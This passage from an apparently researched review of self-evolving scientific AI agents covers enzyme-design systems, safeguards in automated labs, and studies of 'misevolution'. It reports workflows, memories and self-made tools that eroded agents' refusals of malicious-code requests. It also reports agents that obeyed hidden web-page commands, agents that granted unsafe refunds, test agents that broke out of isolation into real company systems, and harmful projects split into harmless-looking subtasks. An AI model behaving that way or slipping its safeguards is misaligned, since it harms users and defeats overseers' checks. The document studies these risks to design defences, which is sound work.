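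For the other two enzymes, EnzymeRSI chose among variants that people had already measured. One enzyme was meant to alter a methylated form of the DNA letter C and leave ordinary C alone. The best variant was Y132C if the researchers tolerated 10 per cent conversion of ordinary C, Y130Q at 50 per cent, and K47T at 60 per cent. The choice therefore depends on the stated objective. Because the variants had already been measured, these results don't show that the system can predict how an unmeasured variant will behave.

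The other enzyme, a DNA polymerase, shows how the order of changes can mislead a search. Two routes led to the same triple mutant, which was 2.6 times as efficient as the original enzyme. The last step raised efficiency from 1.5 to 2.6 times the original on the first route, but lowered it from 3.8 to 2.6 on the second. A search that accepts only improvements would therefore accept this mutant only on the first route.

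ProtoPilot is meant to carry out these decisions in the laboratory. MGI Tech (2026), the parent company of Genoria AI, announced it as a self-evolving multi-agent system that turns a user's requirements into actions on laboratory equipment. In EnzymeRSI's design, ProtoPilot writes the protocol and instrument code, checks them against the available materials and equipment, runs the experiment and revises the procedure based on the result. A smaller model, Operon-S1, handles routine decisions such as whether a plate passes quality control. The enzyme tests covered only one round, and operators did the work the machines could not, so the tests provide little evidence on whether ProtoPilot's procedures improve with experience.

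| Change | What it was based on |
|---|---|
| AutoDNA's reaction conditions | Suggestions from the literature and the model, then new yield measurements |
| The Chalmers system's aminoadipate hypothesis | New measurements from a failed test |
| EnzymeRSI's workflow and algorithms | Predictions scored against archived measurements |
| EnzymeRSI's luciferase nominations | Published measurements and model predictions |
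| EnzymeRSI's choices for the other two enzymes | Existing measurements of the same variants |

*Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes another system, an automated facility that improved a DNA polymerase over three autonomous rounds. The share of successful variants rose from about 60 to 65 and then 70 per cent, and the best variant made 37 per cent fewer sequencing errors than a commercial enzyme. The rising success rate might mean that the system was learning to choose better variants, or it might be due to chance. If each round tested 96 variants, for instance, the standard error of the ten-point rise would be about seven points.

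### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

More rounds help only if the system interprets its measurements correctly. The A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, is a well-known example of this going wrong. A 2023 *Nature* paper reported that it had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*.

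Even when a robot carries out a synthesis perfectly, the software may misidentify the product. Chemists often identify a crystal from the pattern it makes when it scatters X-rays. A target crystal in which two metals alternate in a regular order can produce a pattern very similar to that of a known compound in which the same metals are mixed at random. Software that checks only whether the pattern fits the target may accept the known compound as a new material. Making a second batch would not reveal the mistake, because it would give the same pattern. The software would have to compare the target with known alternatives, and an expert or a different kind of measurement would have to settle doubtful cases.

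AutoDNA's storage test is less exposed to this problem because the researchers knew in advance which sentence the system should return. A search for new materials has no known correct result to check against. If a self-evolving system stored the mislabelled compound as a success, it would favour recipes that produce more mislabelled compounds, much as the toxicity lesson spread in an earlier chapter.

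### Stopping a dangerous command

A wrong command can also damage equipment or hurt someone. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* tested agents on a microscope that scans a surface with a very fine probe. The agents sometimes departed from their instructions, which the paper calls "sleepwalking". Models that did well on questions about materials science did badly at running the experiments, so scores on such questions are a poor basis for letting a model control an instrument. Teams of agents did better than single agents, but small changes in the wording of instructions affected both.

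The simplest safeguard is a hard limit in the instrument's own software. If a well holds 150 microlitres, the software blocks a command to add 200. The limit doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, so a persuasive but mistaken plan can't override it. But it covers only what its designers thought to restrict, and it usually checks each command separately.

Incompatible chemicals are harder to catch by checking each command against its limits. Many lysis buffers, which break cells open, contain guanidine salts that can give off toxic gas when mixed with bleach. Washing a sample with such a buffer and disinfecting waste with bleach are both routine steps within their limits, but the two liquids may mix in the waste bottle. To prevent this, the software has to track what every container holds, including the waste bottle, and check each addition against a list of dangerous combinations.

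A simulator can do this kind of tracking before the program runs, following the liquids, tubes and instruments through every step without using any material. It would have found the missing transfer in AutoDNA's test, because the wells would still have been empty when the heating began. It would not detect a wrong bottle in the rack, because it relies only on its records.

Some systems have a language model check the instructions instead. *AutoLabs* describes a multi-agent system that corrects its own plans for chemistry experiments. The system prepares instructions for Big Kahuna, a robotic workstation at PNNL, a US national laboratory, and its checks can catch errors before the instructions reach the machine, according to R&D World. A scientist and an engineer can take weeks to turn an experiment into steps the robot can carry out (PNNL, 2026), so automating this could save a lot of work.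 But a model that checks its own instructions can repeat the same misinterpretation, a risk that also applies to Mimosa's judge. In the one case Wu and colleagues describe, AutoDNA's programming agent did find its own mistake, but they don't report how many faults it missed.

EnzymeRSI's laboratory work also used fixed checkpoints. At each one, the system checked the experiment against set criteria and could only proceed, hold, ask for a recheck or exclude a sample. These limits make it harder for an agent to improvise when something looks wrong.

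Human approval works best when a person reviews the plan rather than every step. Spending ten seconds on each of the 9,365 steps in AutoDNA's storage run would take 26 hours, and the reviewer would probably stop paying attention long before the end. A short protocol listing the chemicals, quantities, temperatures and waste containers is much easier to review. The software then has to ensure that the instrument code stays within the approved protocol.

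Approving a procedure in advance is harder when agents revise it during a run. AutoDNA's switch from a heater to a thermal cycler was probably harmless, but a new solvent or a higher temperature might not be. An approved plan could therefore list the allowed substitutions and stop the run for new approval before an agent makes any other. The stopping point also has to be safe, since a reaction that needs cooling can't be left until someone returns.

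A laboratory could measure how well its safeguards work by planting known faults in protocols and running them with water instead of the chemicals. The test would show what share of the planted faults got through, such as 5 of 100, and which kinds they were. If the agents write millilitres instead of microlitres and the checking agent repeats the mistake, the requested volume is a thousand times too large, but a limit in the pump's own software can still block it.

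## Does self-revision make a system less safe?

Self-revision often makes a system less safe, at least on the coding, web and customer-service tasks where researchers have tested it. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where a system that revises itself becomes less safe, or drifts from its users' aims, without anyone intending it. In one of their tests, a workflow search made a team of agents better at programming but reduced the share of requests for malicious code that the team refused from 36.3 per cent to 5.6 per cent. How far such results apply to science is less certain.

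### Caution that the score leaves out

A workflow search keeps changes that raise its score. Mimosa's judge gives four scores, none of which concerns safety, and ScienceAgentBench gives no credit for declining a task, because every task has a correct output.

Suppose a workflow refuses 3 of 100 harmless chemistry tasks because they mention poisons. A mutation that tells the agents to "always give a complete answer" gains those three tasks. The same instruction might also make the agents carry out far more harmful requests, but the 100 tasks include none, so the loss never appears in the score. If *S* is the success rate, *H* the share of harmful requests that the system carries out, and *λ* the weight its users place on avoiding harm, the system's real value is

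*V* = *S* − *λH*.

The search measures only *S*, so it accepts a change that raises *S* by 0.03 and *H* by 0.40, even though that change lowers *V* whenever *λ* exceeds 0.075. A rewrite can also drop a check that no test task needs, since doing so doesn't affect the score.

### The workflow that chose the fullest answer

To test workflows, Shao and colleagues ran AFlow for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using Qwen2.5-72B. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent. They then gave the first workflow and the best evolved one the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, a benchmark that asks for eight kinds of malicious software. Refusals fell from 58 to 9, and the number of requests that produced harmful code rose from 87 to 133.

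The evolved workflow generates three answers independently, and a combining step chooses one. This design looks harmless, but Shao and colleagues traced the problem to the combining step, which tended to choose the most detailed answer even when a less detailed one was safer. In their example, it rejected a program that only printed a simulation of an attack and chose one that would communicate with an attacker's server.

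A little arithmetic shows how much damage such a step can do. If each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, and the combining step always prefers an answer that isn't a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three answers do:

0.363³ ≈ 4.8 per cent.

This is close to the 5.6 per cent that Shao and colleagues measured. A majority vote would have left refusals at about 30 per cent. The choice among answers could therefore account for nearly the whole loss, even if the model was as cautious as before. This isn't proof, because real answers from one model aren't independent and the search may also have changed the instructions.

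Shao and colleagues then told the combining step to avoid unsafe solutions. Refusals rose to 13.1 per cent, which recovered 12 of the 49 refusals that the search had lost. They call this a patch, because someone first had to find the step responsible, and nobody can predict which steps a future search will add. The experiment covers one evolved workflow on a model that already produced harmful code for more than half of the requests, so the size of the effect could differ for other workflows or models.

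### Memories of getting things done

To test memory, the team used SE-Agent, a coding agent, with Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the agent distilled strategies from its own attempts to fix software bugs, and its success rate on a 50-task subset rose from 46 to 60 per cent. With those strategies in its input, it refused 54.4 per cent of the RedCode-Gen requests, compared with 99.4 per cent without them, a drop of 72 requests. Only 32 of those 72 led to additional harmful programs. In the other 40 cases, the agent neither refused nor produced what was requested.

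A partial fix was to tell the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. Refusals rose to 66.9 per cent, which recovered only 20 of the 72 lost refusals. The instruction did not reduce the agent's success on the bug-fixing subset, so there is little reason to leave it out.

A second test used 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, the agent's memory recorded that refunds had satisfied customers 99.5 per cent of the time and explanations of company policy 2 per cent of the time. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, the agent issued a refund. None of the seven models made an unsafe choice without memories, but with them, in one run, an automated judge marked 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as unsafe. The reference-only instruction lowered the average unsafe rate from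 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

Shao and colleagues wrote those memories by hand and made the shortcut hard to miss, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would develop one by itself. They also simulated a service agent that built up its own memory over 100 conversations. It was still behaving safely after the 50th, so a test at that point would have found nothing wrong. Some time before the 60th, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by the 60th its safety on ten test questions had collapsed.

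Memories of harmless tasks can make agents more likely to carry out harmful ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. The rate of harmful actions rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models that ran Mimosa's agents, it rose from 48 to 64 per cent on browser tasks when the agent kept updating its memory. When the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 49 per cent, so the longer input did not cause the rise.

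The memories contained mostly information about how to finish a task and almost nothing about when not to start one. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe. When Zhao and colleagues also stored refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

### Tools and retraining

Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks to test the tools that agents make for themselves. In one pair, the agent first writes a tool that unpacks an archive. It later uses the tool on an archive that could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 76 per cent, which is the figure given in the paper's introduction. In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the stored tool was faulty. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool without a necessary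 check.

Their proposed remedy is to scan every new tool for faults and have a model judge its safety again before each reuse. They didn't test this, but they did test a remedy for tools that agents adopt from public code repositories, using 371 samples with hidden malicious code. Without the remedy, the best of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3 per cent of the samples. Telling the model to assess the code's safety before using it raised this to 69.0 per cent, so it still accepted nearly a third. In a system like STELLA, whose agents share a growing collection of tools, one bad tool could affect many later studies.

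Retraining a model on its own work also made it less safe. The Absolute-Zero models gave a smaller share of safe responses after self-training on harmless coding problems. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is so shallow that any later training can erode it. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

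### Newer models, and one result in the other direction

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 models available by January 2026. Across 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the models made unsafe choices an average of 12.5 per cent of the time without memories, 66 per cent with them, and 53 per cent with memories and a safety reminder, though results varied between models.

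| Model | Unsafe choices, no memory | With memory | With memory and reminder | Adopted malicious code | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Reminders about malicious code worked far better on some of these models than on those Shao and colleagues tested, but barely affected Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the misleading memories completely, but Zhao and colleagues found that memory raised its rate of harmful household actions from 30.1 to 39.0 per cent.

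When agents reused their own tools, the rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 24 to 56 per cent. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before self-evolution, but this is true by definition because they count only failures that involve a stored tool. A fairer baseline would be how often the same agents write unsafe code from scratch.

This is only a partial replication because it did not repeat the workflow test. It also comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Shao and several colleagues worked on the original study. Zhao and colleagues, at other institutions, provide more independent support, but only for memory.

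Liu and colleagues also found a case in which self-revision seemed to help. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The team then tested four models on 30 web pages containing hidden commands, before and after giving them a file that one agent had revised. With the revised file, all four models followed the hidden commands less often, by 3 to 20 percentage points.

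A likely reason is that the agents had been reading about safety, which was discussed in 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the network. All four models used the same revised file, so this is one successful revision tested four times. Still, the result fits the other findings that experience makes agents more or less cautious, depending on what the experience contains.

### From coding tasks to science

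Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) made the closest measurement on science agents in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first on their own and then inside five scientific agent systems. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of three responses to a request was harmful.

With GPT-5.2, the rate for plain requests was 2 per cent for the model alone, 24 per cent inside the agent system Biomni and 72 per cent inside DrugAgent. It stayed at 2 per cent inside STELLA, the only one of the five systems described as self-evolving. With GPT-6-Luna, none of the five raised the rate. So the software around a model can make it much less cautious without changing any weights, but it doesn't always do so.

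STELLA's good result did not hold under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker rewords a request based on earlier replies. With the three newer models, all five systems were less safe than the model alone. Switching off STELLA's memory made little difference, so its stored experience was probably not the main cause. Language models judged all the responses, and Lee and colleagues recommend that experts check whether the harmful answers were chemically correct.

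This comparison is between a model and a finished agent, so it doesn't show how safety changes as the agent evolves. Testing this for Mimosa would require comparing its first and final workflows on requests it should refuse.

Some of what went wrong in the coding tests could easily happen in science. A combining step that selects the fullest answer would suit many research tasks, and one AEvo run developed a similar step without being given it. EvoScientist's stored strategies for processing data and training models resemble the action-focused memories that Zhao and colleagues tested. EvoScientist also stores failures, but these are methods that didn't work rather than requests it should have declined.

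Some of the evidence is less relevant. RedCode-Gen uses openly malicious requests that few scientists would make. The published tests did not use Mimosa's archive, so the system had no record of past successes that could make it more likely to take risks.

In ordinary research, caution more often means stopping when the data are bad. Agents on DMAIC-Bench already tended to continue when they should have stopped, and a memory full of completed analyses could plausibly make this worse. A simple test would be to run the paired go and no-go tasks with an empty memory and then with one filled from successful studies.

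### When each agent sees a harmless part

Some research is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm people. For example, a model that predicts toxicity helps chemists avoid dangerous compounds but could also help someone find them. Whether a request is acceptable can therefore depend on its purpose, and when a workflow is divided among agents, they tend to receive their tasks without that information.

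An agent that would refuse a harmful project if it saw the whole may be given only a routine part of it, such as a literature search, calculation or file conversion. This can happen without anyone disguising the request, because the meta-orchestrator's job is to divide it into smaller tasks. The meta-orchestrator sees the whole request and can refuse it, but it may never see the whole of a project spread over several sessions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions tests of a related problem, in which an attack is split across the turns of one conversation.

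It is better to review the original request before the system divides it, and then to review the combined result alongside that request. Checking each subtask more strictly wouldn't help much, since the subtasks may be harmless on their own. Passing a short statement of purpose to every agent would also give each one a basis for refusing, and would add only a few sentences to its input. A single agent that plays every role has an advantage because it has access to the whole history.

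These reviews also need testing on legitimate work, because a check that blocks every study of toxins or pathogens would stop much of the research that protects people from them. Even a good check is of little use if the system can remove it in a later mutation to save time.

### Safeguards for a system that keeps changing

In their deployment checklist, Shao and colleagues first recommend that agents run code only in a sandbox, with hard limits on files, networks and computing power. They also recommend a permanent log of every self-modification, a safety test before each update, a way to return to an earlier version, and human review of any change to the system's goals or safety rules.

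An incident in July 2026 showed that isolation can fail, which is a reason not to rely on it alone. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Chen and colleagues discuss the incident without blaming self-evolution for it. Because it happened during a test of hacking ability, it can't be used to estimate how often a chemistry workflow would escape.

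Checks on self-modification still tend to test only whether the software works. In Xu (2026), *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, an agent rewrites its own harness, the code that organises its instructions, tools and memory. The new version replaces the old one if it changes only the permitted files, adds no more than a set number of lines and completes a trial run with a stand-in model. A harness that made the agent less cautious could pass all of these checks. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts a change only if regression tests show that the agent's pass rate has not fallen, and acknowledges that higher-stakes changes need stronger barriers.

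A safety test after each accepted change would fill this gap, as long as it compares the new version with the original one. If the test has 160 harmful requests and the original refuses 90 per cent of them, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so a reasonable rule might tolerate a fall of up to 5 points as noise. If each version were compared only with the one before it, ten changes that each lose 4 points would all pass, and refusals would drop from 90 to 50 per cent. Comparing every version with the original would stop this at the second change, when the total fall reaches 8 points. The test should also include harmless requests that look suspicious, or the system could pass by refusing everything.

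When many versions are tested, an unsafe one may pass by luck, so the version people will use needs a final test on requests not used in the search.

The cost of testing depends on how often a system writes new workflows. AFlow's users keep one workflow for many tasks, so the cost of testing it is spread across them. Mimosa writes a workflow for every task. Testing one with 160 requests would cost about $61, based on $0.38 for an unrevised run with DeepSeek, compared with $1.70 for the entire search. The actual cost would be lower because workflows that refuse a request stop early. It would still be more practical to test Mimosa's meta-orchestrator thoroughly whenever its model or instructions change, and to give each new workflow only a few test cases close to its own task. A gene analysis workflow could receive the same request once with a harmful purpose and once with unusable data.

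When a system fails a safety test, it needs to return to a version that passed. Xu's system keeps the old harness if an update fails its engineering checks, and the same mechanism could serve a safety test. But the unsafe version may already have saved lessons and tools that the older version will use, so the rollback has to restore the workflow, memory and tools together. Chen and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers and found little evidence on repairing what a system had derived from a bad update, or on whether the problem returns once the system resumes evolving. A convincing test of a rollback would let the restored system evolve again and then repeat the safety test.

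The last safeguard is to prevent the search from changing some parts of the system. Xu's agent can edit any file in its harness, but not the interface that calls the model, runs commands and records what happened. In a scientific system, the fixed part should also include the safety tests, the list of permitted tools and the rules for stopping.

Fixing each agent's safety instructions would not have been enough in the AFlow experiment, because the caution disappeared when the combining step chose among the agents' answers. At least one safety check therefore has to come after the last step that the search can change.
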